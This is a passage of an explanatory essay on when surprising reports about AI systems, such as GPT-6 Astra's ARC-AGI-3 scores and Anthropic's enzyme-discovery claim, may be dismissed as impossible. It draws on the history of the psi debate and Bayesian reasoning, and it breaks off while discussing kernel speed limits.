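# When a surprising report about an AI system may be dismissed as impossible

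## What it means to reject a report as impossible

Developers, testing organisations and independent researchers regularly publish surprising reports about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as that a model proved a theorem, broke into a company's servers, or failed at a puzzle that most people find easy. A report is a public statement that a named system did, or failed to do, a stated thing under stated conditions. Some readers examine the evidence for it. Others dismiss the report, meaning that they reject it without examining its evidence, because they believe that a law of nature, a mathematical theorem, an account of how the system works or a general rule about such systems makes it impossible. That law, theorem, account or rule is the theoretical ground of their rejection.

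The argument is older than computers, and critics of psychical research have long used it against psi, the collective name for telepathy, clairvoyance, precognition and moving objects by thought. They argue that physics rules out such powers, so every report of them must come from error or fraud, and nobody needs to examine the individual experiments.

Dismissing a report as impossible saves time, and no one can examine every report. But a headline about an AI system usually contains several claims, and a theoretical argument that rules out one of them may not apply to the others.

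### Observation, capability and interpretation

Suppose a system answers a hard chemistry exam question. The observation is that, on a certain day and with certain software around it, the system produced text that matched the marking key. From this, someone infers that the system has the capability to answer questions of that sort. A capability is something a system can do reliably under stated conditions. A newspaper then adds an interpretation, that the system understands chemistry.

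Each step needs its own support, and one can fail while the others hold. One correct answer does not establish that the system would get the next ten right, and even ten would not settle what understanding is. A philosopher may argue, perhaps soundly, that a program that predicts text cannot understand anything. That would rule out interpreting the answers as understanding, but the text would still match the marking key, and an examiner worried about cheating would have the same problem as before.

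A theoretical argument therefore justifies dismissing the whole report only if it rules out the observation itself, under the conditions in which it was made. Few of the arguments people raise against surprising AI results are meant to do this. Most are about what the system "really" does, and a reader who fully accepts them still has to explain the result.

### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. The same day ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that produces a series of reasoning tests, published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3. This test consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens, and its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave two headline scores, 62.7% and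 99.9%, for the same model on the same set of games.

The difference lay in the harness, the software around a model during a test, which manages its memory, tools and attempts. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compresses long histories so that earlier work stays usable. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, put it plainly: the model was the same in both runs, and only the amount of its own thinking that it could retain had changed. That is nearly right. The two headline scores also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at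 equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the two scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The effort setting matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. More effort didn't always help with the Standard harness, since the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

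Neither score shows that the other is wrong, because each measures a model together with a harness. Astra scored 62.7% with an interface that ARC Prize keeps the same for every company's model, so that anyone can compare them, and 99.9% with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

A doubter can accept Astra's reported scores and still reject many of the conclusions people drew from them, such as the comparison with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% uses a Sol score from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without that caveat. The harness is easy to leave out, and the opening passage of the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without mentioning one. When both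 models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so a doubter who rejects the inflated comparison still has to explain an eightfold rise.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A doubter may raise a narrower objection to this comparison, accepting the result but denying that Astra learns faster than people in general. ARC Prize itself describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended, and says they lack the complexity of the real world.

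The largest claim is that Astra amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted at the launch that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". According to Business Standard, OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials. ARC Prize and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, both declined to call Astra AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and probably a genuine advance, named the robustness of its new abilities as the main open question, and denied that success on the test was proof of AGI. He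 doubts the interpretation and part of the inferred capability, which he can do without disputing any of the games.

A report of failure also combines an observation with an inference, and the observation can be true even when the inference is weak. Before Astra's launch, GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 could easily have been taken as proof that models of its type cannot learn unfamiliar rules. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's later rerun of the model with retained reasoning and compressed histories. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect from the same kind of change in its own runs with Astra. Sol's original low scores were accurate, but they were weak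 evidence of what such models cannot do because they showed only what Sol did with one harness.

### The enzyme system

A second case, from the same month, depends on the words "novel" and "autonomously". On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced a result from its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

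The observation is more modest than the announcement. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic set about 950 Claude agents to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In about 21 hours, the agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside a reverse transcriptase in a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the repeats and a neighbouring gene appeared to be new. Laboratory work by Anthropic's staff indicated that the repeats give rise to a series of distinct short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does. *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic's chief executive,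 Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary".

The company's scientists concluded from this that language models can detect anomalies without help and go on to "initiate biological discoveries" (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*).

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his group had identified and characterised the same sequences in 2022, four years earlier, but had never published them. He also said that the group had used Claude heavily and that it had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his correspondence with collaborators. He has no proof that Anthropic's result drew on any of this material, and thinks it more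 likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the agents towards them.

Mestre accepts that the repeats exist and claims to have found them first, which if anything makes the observation more secure. He disputes the interpretation that the discovery was new, that Claude made it on its own, and that the system resembles CRISPR. His two explanations are that Claude had met the answer before or that people had steered it there. Either, if true, would also weaken the case that Claude can pick out an anomaly unaided. Both are ordinary explanations, meaning that they account for the report without a new capability. Yoon and colleagues counter them with session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agent did during the search, but weaker evidence of what the model had met beforehand.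 A reader who dismissed the story on the ground that machines cannot make discoveries would never get as far as asking what the model had already met, which can be investigated.

### Three verdicts and two errors

A reader can dismiss a report, check it or accept it. Dismissing it means rejecting it without examining its evidence. Checking it means withholding judgement while examining the evidence, which may take ten minutes of reviewing the test conditions or several months of trying to reproduce the result. Accepting it means treating it as true for the purpose at hand. A reader who checks a report and finds it false has also rejected it, but has not dismissed it.

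A reader can go wrong by dismissing a true report or by accepting a false one. Accepting a false report is easier to discover, because people tend to rely on what they accept and can notice the mistake when something goes wrong as a result. People who dismiss a true report never see the evidence that would have corrected them. It is easy to avoid only one of these errors, since a reader who dismisses every report never accepts a false one. Checking a report reduces the risk of both errors but takes time and money.

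### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

How strongly a report should move a reader depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and on how well the report separates a true claim from a false one. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

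The prior odds come from the prior, the probability assigned to the claim before the report. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For a test or an observer with a known record, the denominator is the false-positive rate, which is how often it gives a positive result when the claim is false. The posterior odds are the odds after the report.

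Suppose a rare heron visits a marsh on one day in a thousand, so the prior odds that it is there today are 1 to 999. A birdwatcher reports seeing it. She reports the heron on 90% of the days it is present, and mistakes a more common bird for it on 1% of the days it is absent. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. The posterior odds are therefore 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

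The birdwatcher is a good observer, but she is still probably wrong, because on so many days only more common birds are there. David Hume's eighteenth-century maxim about testimony for miracles rests on a similar comparison. But the 8% chance that she is right is eighty times the chance before her report, and walking to the marsh takes little effort, so it is sensible to check. If a second birdwatcher with the same record reports the heron from another hide, without having heard of the first sighting and without being prone to the same mistake, the odds rise by another factor of 90, to about 8 to 1, or 89%. A fuller calculation would split the bottom of the ratio, which is the chance of a report when no heron is there, among explanations such as honest mistakes and hoaxes.

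### Impossible, very improbable, unsupported

People use these words almost interchangeably when they reject a report, although they call for different responses.

Rejecting a report as impossible, in the strict sense, means assigning it a prior probability of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the conclusion, and examining it would be a waste of time. This is a justified response to a report of an even prime number greater than two.

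A claim is very improbable when its prior probability is small but above zero. Strong enough evidence can overcome that prior, so the reader usually needs to check how strong the evidence is, unless the prior is so low, or the source so unreliable, that no evidence they are likely to find would change their conclusion.

A claim is "unsupported" if it lacks evidence, whatever its prior probability. An anonymous post saying that a restaurant has closed may be unsupported but quite likely true. A lottery winner's claim to have won is very improbable beforehand but very well supported once the winner shows the ticket. The natural response to an unsupported claim is to ask for the evidence.

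It matters which of these a doubter means, because "impossible" justifies dismissing a report much more readily than the others do. Outside pure mathematics, it is also hard to use the word strictly. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that a theoretical reason for calling a claim impossible is correct and applies to the case, and thinks the claim has a one in ten chance of being true if the reason is wrong or doesn't apply. The prior is then 10% of 1%, or one in a thousand. This is the same prior as in the heron example, so one report as reliable as the birdwatcher's would raise the claim's probability to 8%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 89%.

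## The argument that psychic powers are impossible, and the replies

### Hume on miracles

Most dismissals of psi rely on reasoning from a chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. People learn the laws of nature from long experience without exceptions, and they learn from experience that witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes. Someone who hears of a miracle therefore has to judge which is less likely, that the law failed or that the witness is wrong. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous than the fact which it endeavours to establish".

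The maxim allows testimony to establish an extraordinary event. Hume wrote that if writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, philosophers should accept the darkness and look for its cause. For the miracle stories people actually tell, in a passage that the Gifford Archives reproduce, he required enough witnesses of good sense, education and integrity, with reputations to lose, testifying to events so public that any deception would have come to light. He thought that no miracle in history had met these conditions.

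Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, although the reports were true. He explained that frost was outside the prince's experience but not contrary to it. This distinction keeps coming up in the dispute over psi, because people easily confuse a phenomenon that scientists have never observed with one that science rules out.

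Hume went further than comparing probabilities when a miracle was reported in support of a new religion. People had so often used false miracles for this purpose that, he thought, a sensible person could reject another such report without examining it. This dismissal rests on the poor record of such reports as well as on the laws of nature.

### Price's argument

On 26 August 1955 the journal *Science* published "Science and the Supernatural" by George Price, a research associate in medicine at the University of Minnesota. It mainly criticized J. B. Rhine, who ran the Parapsychology Laboratory at Duke University, and S. G. Soal, a mathematician at the University of London. Both tested ESP by having people guess cards. In Soal's telepathy tests, one person knew which of five symbols was the target, and another tried to name it. Chance alone gives about 5 correct answers in 25. Soal reported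 that some people averaged 8 or 10 over long periods.

Time's *Science Challenge to Psi* reported that Price had believed in parapsychology himself until he read Hume. He now held that the findings came from clerical and statistical errors and from accidental sensory clues, and that whatever these could not explain came from deliberate fraud or "mildly abnormal mental conditions". Leaving that last possibility aside, his argument about the best experiments has four steps:

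1. ESP conflicts with established science.
2. The evidence for that science is far stronger than the evidence that any particular experimenter is honest.
3. Chance, error and sensory clues cannot explain the results of the best experiments, so only ESP or fraud remains.
4. Fraud is therefore the more reasonable explanation of those results.

In the third step, Price agreed that the experimenters' statistics were sound and that the usual objections to their methods failed against the best of their work. He then described several ways in which Soal could have cheated. He had no direct evidence that Soal had done so, but the argument doesn't require any, since fraud is the only explanation left once the others are ruled out.

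Price also said what would change his mind. He wanted a single experiment that nobody had to accept on "faith in human honesty", and proposed running it before a committee of twelve prominent men, all but one of them hostile to parapsychology. He hoped a successful test would satisfy even "the most hostile, pigheaded and skeptical critics", as quoted in the Parapsychology Foundation's biographical entry on him. He would have had no reason to propose this test if he had thought ESP strictly impossible.

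### Does ESP conflict with science?

*Science* received many letters, some of them furious, and on 6 January 1956 it printed four of them with an answer from Price and a rejoinder from Rhine. In *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956), Paul Meehl, who chaired the psychology department at Price's university, and the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the first two steps of Price's argument. They held that Price needed two hypotheses: that ESP is incompatible with modern science, and that modern science is complete and correct. If ESP is compatible with science, nobody has to choose between believing the science and believing the experimenters. If science is incomplete or mistaken, an experimenter who reports something new may have found one of the gaps.

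They compared Price to someone who called Albert Michelson and Edward Morley liars. In 1887 these two physicists looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, and found none. There was more evidence for the theory of the time than for the two men's honesty, so by Price's reasoning a reader should have suspected them of fraud.

Price had claimed that ESP conflicts with science in eight ways, and Meehl and Scriven called seven of these claims unjustified. Their answers to three of his claims show how they argued.

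Price's first objection was that distance does not weaken ESP, although it weakens known signals. Meehl and Scriven replied that nobody knows how strong a signal ESP would need. The signal might weaken enormously and still be strong enough at long range, much as a text message reads the same beside the phone mast and several miles away.

Price also said that shielding does not block ESP. Meehl and Scriven replied that the experiments showed this only for shielding against electromagnetic radiation. Detectors had found no such radiation passing from agent to percipient, so it was hardly surprising that blocking it made no difference.

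Price also objected that people do not get better at ESP with practice and tend to lose the ability, which he thought had no parallel among known mental functions. Meehl and Scriven answered that an experiment on learning should reward or correct the guesser after each trial. They knew of no experiment that had done this and still found no learning. Even if one had, that would not make ESP supernatural, because adults' ordinary reflexes don't improve with practice either.

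The answer about learning is the strongest of the three, because it identifies an experiment that nobody had done. The other two defend ESP by assuming a carrier that no instrument has found, that weakens with distance to an unknown degree, and that some unknown material might block. Price could not name a law that such a carrier would break, so these answers refute the claim that ESP contradicts known laws, but they give no reason to think the carrier exists.

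The eighth charge concerned precognition. Meehl and Scriven admitted that physics had no suitable kind of explanation for it, but added that precognition was "not a phenomenon in physics". This is hard to accept, because a percipient's spoken or written guess is a physical event, and in precognition it supposedly depends on another physical event that has not yet happened.

Their second hypothesis is stronger than Price's argument requires. He compares two bodies of evidence, so he needs only the relevant science, even if incomplete, to be much more likely to be right than the experimenter is to be honest. Dael Wolfle, the acting editor of *Science*, took a middle position in *Extrasensory Perception* (1956), which he signed D.W. He argued that a conflict with accepted science makes ESP highly improbable but does not make the reports false, and that new evidence can make an improbable claim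 probable.

### How well supported is the science?

Rhine (1956), in *Comments on "Science and the Supernatural"*, agreed with Price that there was a conflict. He described a "head-on collision" between the results of parapsychology and mechanism, his term for the view that physical law governs everything about human beings. He disagreed with Price about which should be given up.

Rhine argued that no experiment had ever confirmed mechanism as a universal law. Physical theory had worked where physicists had applied it, and scientists had then formed the habit of assuming that it would work everywhere. They could rule out other principles in nature only if they understood nature completely, and they did not. One well-established exception would be enough to refute mechanism, and Rhine believed he had found one.

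Price's critics defended psi on incompatible grounds. Meehl and Scriven said that ESP broke no known law, while Rhine valued it because it did not fit the physical picture of the world. Price noticed this and wrote that he agreed with Rhine that there was a conflict.

Rhine was right that the success of physics does not prove that physics explains all of nature, as the philosophy of mechanism holds. But his argument is stronger against mechanism than against the particular findings that make ESP unlikely. Physiologists can trace how light reaches the eye and how a signal then travels along a nerve, and they have found no comparable route by which a card in another room could affect a guess. Someone who rejects mechanism still has this reason to doubt ESP.

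### Bridgman's doubt about probability

Percy Bridgman, an emeritus professor of physics at Harvard, made a different objection in *Probability, Logic, and ESP* (1956). He thought Hume's position irrefutable but did not want to accuse anyone of fraud. He suspected a flaw in the reasoning that treated high scores as evidence of psychic powers.

ESP researchers argued that their scores would be extremely unlikely if the subjects were only guessing. Bridgman accepted their arithmetic but objected that probability never strictly applies to a single concrete event. If someone throws a die and gets a six, nothing about that throw can show that the chance of a six was one in six. He had a similar worry about tables of random numbers, since anyone who has the published table can predict every number in it. He wrote that ESP had no regularities and no repeatable experiment, and that he would not accept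 a phenomenon that depended so heavily on probability.

Price rejected this alternative to ESP and fraud. Soal had often alternated telepathy runs, in which the agent knew which symbols the code cards stood for, with clairvoyance runs, in which the agent did not. The clairvoyance scores were what ordinary probability theory predicts, but the telepathy scores were much higher. A flaw in probability theory should have affected both. In his rejoinder, Rhine agreed that Price had refuted Bridgman's objection.

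Their answer is partly convincing. The clairvoyance runs served as a control, which can detect a fault that affects both conditions alike. A control is much less useful against someone who keeps the records and knows which runs are supposed to succeed.

### Fraud and the proposed test

Rhine, Soal, and Meehl and Scriven objected to the accusation of fraud. Meehl and Scriven called it irresponsible, because Price had not tried to verify it, and pointless, because any experiment may be fraudulent, however many people witness it. Rhine complained that Price had not found tangible evidence against even one parapsychologist.

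Soal objected that Price's methods of cheating all required the agent to conspire with the experimenter or the percipient, and called the article "a diatribe of unsupported conjecture". He placed his hopes in repetition, writing that one might suspect two or three experimenters of faking their results, but not scores of them. Rhine (1956) likewise argued in *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis* that independent confirmation protects science against fraud. He added that the evidence would stand even if readers set aside all of his own work and Soal's.

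Price (1956), in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?*, replied that three of his procedures did not need the agent's help. He also quoted Soal, who in 1947 had complained of American researchers' "showmanship" and had written that marvels like theirs "simply do not happen in England", or that people there quickly exposed them as tricks. Soal had treated fraud as a reasonable explanation for other people's results.

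Meehl and Scriven called the jury in Price's proposed test superfluous, because by his own reasoning people should believe that the jurors lied before believing that the test had succeeded. Price replied that the solution would then be a larger jury. Meehl and Scriven would be right if ESP had a prior probability of zero, since no number of jurors could then help. But if the prior is merely very small, a larger jury would help, because each additional independent and hostile juror makes a conspiracy less likely. Price's reply therefore makes sense only if he thought ESP very improbable rather than impossible, which is a weaker position than his inference of fraud had suggested.

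Rhine saw nothing wrong in principle with the physical arrangements, including sealing the targets in metal containers, but he objected to the conclusion Price would draw from a failure. He argued that a negative result would prove nothing because ESP came and went, operated largely unconsciously and could not be produced on demand. Wolfle answered that nobody can produce a rainbow or an earthquake at will either, yet scientists study both by waiting for them. He argued that if ESP is real, it should sometimes appear under fraud-proof conditions, given enough subjects and enough failures. By this reasoning, a long run of failures would count against even an erratic ability.

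Rhine also thought that parapsychologists had already met such a challenge. In the 1930s, seven psychologists had set out conditions for a convincing experiment. Rhine said that J. G. Pratt and J. L. Woodruff had met those conditions without converting any of the seven. Price found that the conditions required at least two psychologists, generally regarded in the profession as competent experimenters, to direct the work, with one on duty throughout. Pratt and Woodruff's experiment had not met that requirement.

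In the same reply, Price wrote that his argument depended on two hypotheses: that earlier demonstrations had not convinced most scientists, and that a convincing experiment was possible. He denied that it depended on the two that Meehl and Scriven had attributed to him. He also asked why neither Rhine nor Soal would take on the experiment when neither had found a technical fault in it.

Price had proposed the test in his original article, so he did not invent this defence afterwards. But the defence supports asking for a better experiment before believing in ESP, which is different from concluding that Soal probably cheated. That accusation relied on ESP's conflict with science, the comparison with honesty and the elimination of every other explanation. Price needed only the gaps in the existing experiments to justify asking for a better one, and someone who thought ESP quite likely could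 have made the same request.

### Soal's records

In January 1972, more than sixteen years after the article, Price withdrew his accusation in a three-sentence letter, *Apology to Rhine and Soal* (Price, 1972). He wrote that a year of correspondence with Rhine had convinced him that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine, and that he suspected he had been similarly unfair to Soal. He mentioned no new evidence about any experiment.

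Meanwhile, others had been building the case against Soal, which took thirty years and many independent researchers, according to The Skeptic's *S.G. Soal*. In 1941 Gretl Albert, who had acted as an agent, or sender, in Soal's tests of Basil Shackleton, said that she had seen Soal altering figures on a record sheet, but her accusation did not become public until 1960. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel found odd patterns in where the hits fell on the score sheets. Soal did not think the patterns were accidental and attributed them to an effect of unknown origin, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Hansel asked students to place dots "at random" on a similar form, and they produced similar patterns, which suggested that somebody had filled in the sheets by hand.

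Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, published the decisive evidence in 1978, three years after Soal's death. She used a computer to compare the lists of digits that had determined the targets. Some stretches of digits occurred more than once, and some of the repeats had extra digits inserted. The extra digits tended to fall where Shackleton had scored a hit, and when she removed them, his score dropped to about chance. Soal could have produced this pattern by leaving gaps in the list and filling them in once he knew the guesses.

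The Psi Encyclopedia article *Samuel George Soal* now calls the affair the most serious case of fraud in the history of parapsychology. That judgement carries weight because the encyclopedia's publisher, the Society for Psychical Research, has no reason to exaggerate the damage.

Soal's precautions focused on the people he was testing. The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes his remark that if experimenters "are not to be trusted", there is no point in their doing experiments. According to Price, the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested simple recording devices to Soal in 1948, and Soal gave what he himself called a "perfectly devastating reply". A machine that recorded the target and the guess at the moment of each trial would have made the kind of manipulation Markwick found much harder.

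Price had therefore been right about Soal's results, although he had since apologised and his premises were still in dispute. This supports his argument less than it may seem to. The conflict with science counted equally against every positive ESP result, so it gave no way to distinguish a forger from an honest experimenter who had made a mistake. It also led Price to suspect the wrong method of fraud, since most of the schemes he described needed accomplices and Soal could have cheated alone. Markwick could identify the false digits because she examined the records.

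Her findings do bear on one of Price's premises. In 1956 several of his critics wrote as though fraud by a respected academic was too far-fetched to discuss. The Soal case shows that such a person could falsify a large, well-known body of work for years in front of reputable observers. Anyone judging a similar experiment should therefore assign a higher chance to fraud. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used Soal's tests with another percipient, Gloria Stewart, to show how the chance of deception limits what high scores can prove.

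Her evidence that Soal forged his lists does not support the first premise, because the forgery has no bearing on whether ESP conflicts with physics. A reader who rejects every surprising result will always be right about the frauds, so a fair assessment of that policy must also count the true results it rejects, such as Michelson and Morley's.

### "The data are irrelevant"

In 2019, the psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock made a stricter form of the argument in *American Psychologist* and the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. They were replying to a 2018 review in *American Psychologist* by Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University. The review covered many meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier experiments, and concluded that the evidence for psi was comparable to the evidence for accepted effects in psychology and medicine. Reber and Alcock wrote that they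 had not examined the data, because "the data are irrelevant". They argued that pigs cannot fly, so any data that show flying pigs must come from bad methods, bad analysis or fraud.

They said that psi would violate four principles of science. In his commentary *Reassessing the “Impossible”* (2019), Bryan Williams of the Psychical Research Foundation quotes their arguments and answers them in turn.

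Reber and Alcock argued that psi violates the first principle, causality, because nobody had proposed a causal mechanism for it. Williams replied that there are published theories of psi with testable hypotheses. Even if those theories are wrong, an effect can lack a known mechanism without violating causality. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

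The second was time's arrow, the principle that causes come before their effects, which precognition appears to break. Williams replied that many equations in physics work in both directions of time, and that physicists still debate whether a later event can influence an earlier one. This gives little support to a person who claims to know tomorrow's card, because the same equations describe a world in which eggs break and never reassemble. Precognition was also the only one of Price's charges that Meehl and Scriven had not called unjustified, and it remains the hardest for a defender of psi to answer.

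The third was thermodynamics. Reber and Alcock argued that if the future affected the present, energy would appear from nowhere. Williams answered that this assumes ESP works by sending energy, and cited experiments in which it seemed to work inside electrically shielded cages and in a submersible several hundred metres under the sea. Those experiments are disputed. His logical point holds without them, because a law about energy cannot exclude a process that transfers none, but he does not say what the process might be.

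The fourth was the inverse square law, under which a signal that spreads evenly in all directions falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Reber and Alcock said psi does not weaken this way. Meehl and Scriven's 1956 answer still applies, since a weakened signal may be strong enough to detect.

Each of these replies shows that Reber and Alcock had not demonstrated a contradiction, but the replies rely on incompatible descriptions of psi. The reply about distance depends on there being a signal that fades, while the reply about energy depends on there being no signal. A defender can avoid each law by changing the description of psi, but the resulting claim is too vague for physics to rule out or support.

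Reber and Alcock also asked why, if people can influence dice in a laboratory, they do not do so at the craps tables. Williams replied that the effects are too small and intermittent to overcome the casino's advantage. That explains why gamblers don't get rich, but it explains less well why the effect would not show up in a casino's records, which cover far more throws than any laboratory has made. Players who want different numbers might, however, cancel one another out. The objection is that evidence that should exist if psi were real is missing, and the defender has to account for its absence. Critics can raise this objection without calling psi impossible.

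Cardeña (2019), in *The Data Are Irrelevant*, mainly objected that Reber and Alcock had concluded that parapsychology had failed to produce evidence while declining to read the evidence it offered. He also questioned their authority to speak for physics. They had consulted two unnamed experts in quantum mechanics, while he had consulted three physicists, one of them a Nobel laureate. In five surveys, all from before 1985, between 3% and 14% of scientists had called psi impossible. Cardeña conceded that physicists who are open to psi may be wrong, and argued only that its compatibility with physics is in dispute. His evidence supports that claim, though a scientist who declines to call psi impossible may still think it extremely unlikely.

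The Journal of Scientific Exploration printed both commentaries alongside others, including one by George Williams whose title is a question about whether to accept sceptics' arguments for ignoring the psi data. Reber and Alcock had used Hume much as Price had, but Price, after inferring fraud, named an experiment that would change his mind, while Reber and Alcock held that no experiment could change theirs. Their position is justified only if the four principles rule psi out with certainty.

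Sceptics can doubt psychic powers without calling them impossible. Skeptical Inquirer (1979) published a talk that the philosopher Paul Kurtz, a leading critic of paranormal claims, gave in April 1978 in a debate with Rhine. Kurtz objected to words such as "supernatural" because they mark a limit to knowledge and leave little room for science. He said that nobody can settle the boundaries of investigation before inquiry begins. Forty years later the same magazine published Reber and Alcock's article "Why Parapsychological Claims Cannot Be True".

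### Turing's telepathic guesser

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), one of the founding papers on machine intelligence, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could think, the last of which was based on extrasensory perception (ESP).

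Turing wrote that psychic phenomena seem to contradict all our usual scientific ideas, and that he would have liked to discredit them. "Unfortunately", he wrote, "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming." He imagined an interrogator who asks both players to name the suit of a card in his hand. Chance gives 100 correct answers in 400. The machine, guessing at random, might get 104, while a telepathic person might get 130, and the interrogator would know which was which. Turing thought this objection was quite strong. He proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

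Turing named no experiments, but Soal's were among the best known in Britain at the time. As Price's critics would recommend, Turing trusted the reported data over his theoretical expectations, but at least some of the most impressive data available to him were false. Refusing to dismiss a report does not prevent error unless someone also checks the report, and in 1950 the evidence that would expose Soal was still in Soal's private records.

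More recent critics have compared belief in language models, programs that produce text by predicting it, with belief in psychics. In *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023), the software writer Baldur Bjarnason gave two explanations for the apparent intelligence of chatbots. Either the industry had accidentally created a new kind of mind on unknown principles, or the intelligence was an illusion in the user's mind. He preferred the second, and argued that chatbots create this illusion as a stage psychic does, by making plausible statements that listeners fit to their own circumstances.

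Bjarnason's argument has the same third and fourth steps as Price's, with illusion in place of fraud, and it also depends on ruling out the alternatives. One alternative is that a system can do some of the things people credit it with without being a mind. Illusion may explain why a user feels that a chatbot understands her, but it cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which do not depend on how observers felt about the model.

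### The general form of the argument

Without its references to psi, the argument runs as follows:

1. An accepted theory rules out what the report describes.
2. The theory has more evidence behind it than the reliability of the report does.
3. Error, illusion or fraud could have produced the report.
4. The report is therefore probably false.
5. Nobody needs to examine its evidence.

Price stopped at the fourth step and asked for an experiment. Reber and Alcock went on to the fifth, which does not follow from the fourth alone. A report that is probably false may still deserve an hour's examination if checking it takes little effort or the matter is important.

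The argument can fail because the reported event may not conflict with theory. A theory may not cover the event, or may rule it out only under an added assumption, such as that ESP travels as radiation. Anyone making the argument should be able to name the law and show which part of the report would break it. Price and his successors found this harder than they expected, except for precognition.

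The argument can also fail because the theory it relies on lacks enough support. A broad philosophy drawn from the success of a well-tested law does not have the same support as the law, but critics often argue as if it did. Even a well-tested law has support only for the conditions in which people have tested it, which is why Hume's prince could reason well about frost and still be wrong.

The remaining weak point is the estimate of how likely error or fraud is. Price's critics set it too low in Soal's case, and Price had only general reasons for setting it high. A good estimate depends on details that no theory of physics provides, such as who kept the records, who could have altered them and whether anyone hostile was watching.

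## Testing the ground: physical limits and mathematical theorems

A critic who names a particular law or theorem has a stronger case than one who appeals to science in general, because readers can check whether it applies. They can identify exactly what it rules out and compare the conditions under which it holds with the system and task in the report. If every condition is met, the report must be wrong somewhere. Even a sound theorem may have no bearing on the report if one of its conditions fails.

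### A speed limit for a chip

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. As Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

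A chip has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data to and from its memory. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of kernel-writing problems, uses these two rates to work out the least time a task can take. Its example is the multiplication of two square matrices, each with 4,096 rows, on an Nvidia H100 chip:

- The multiplication needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
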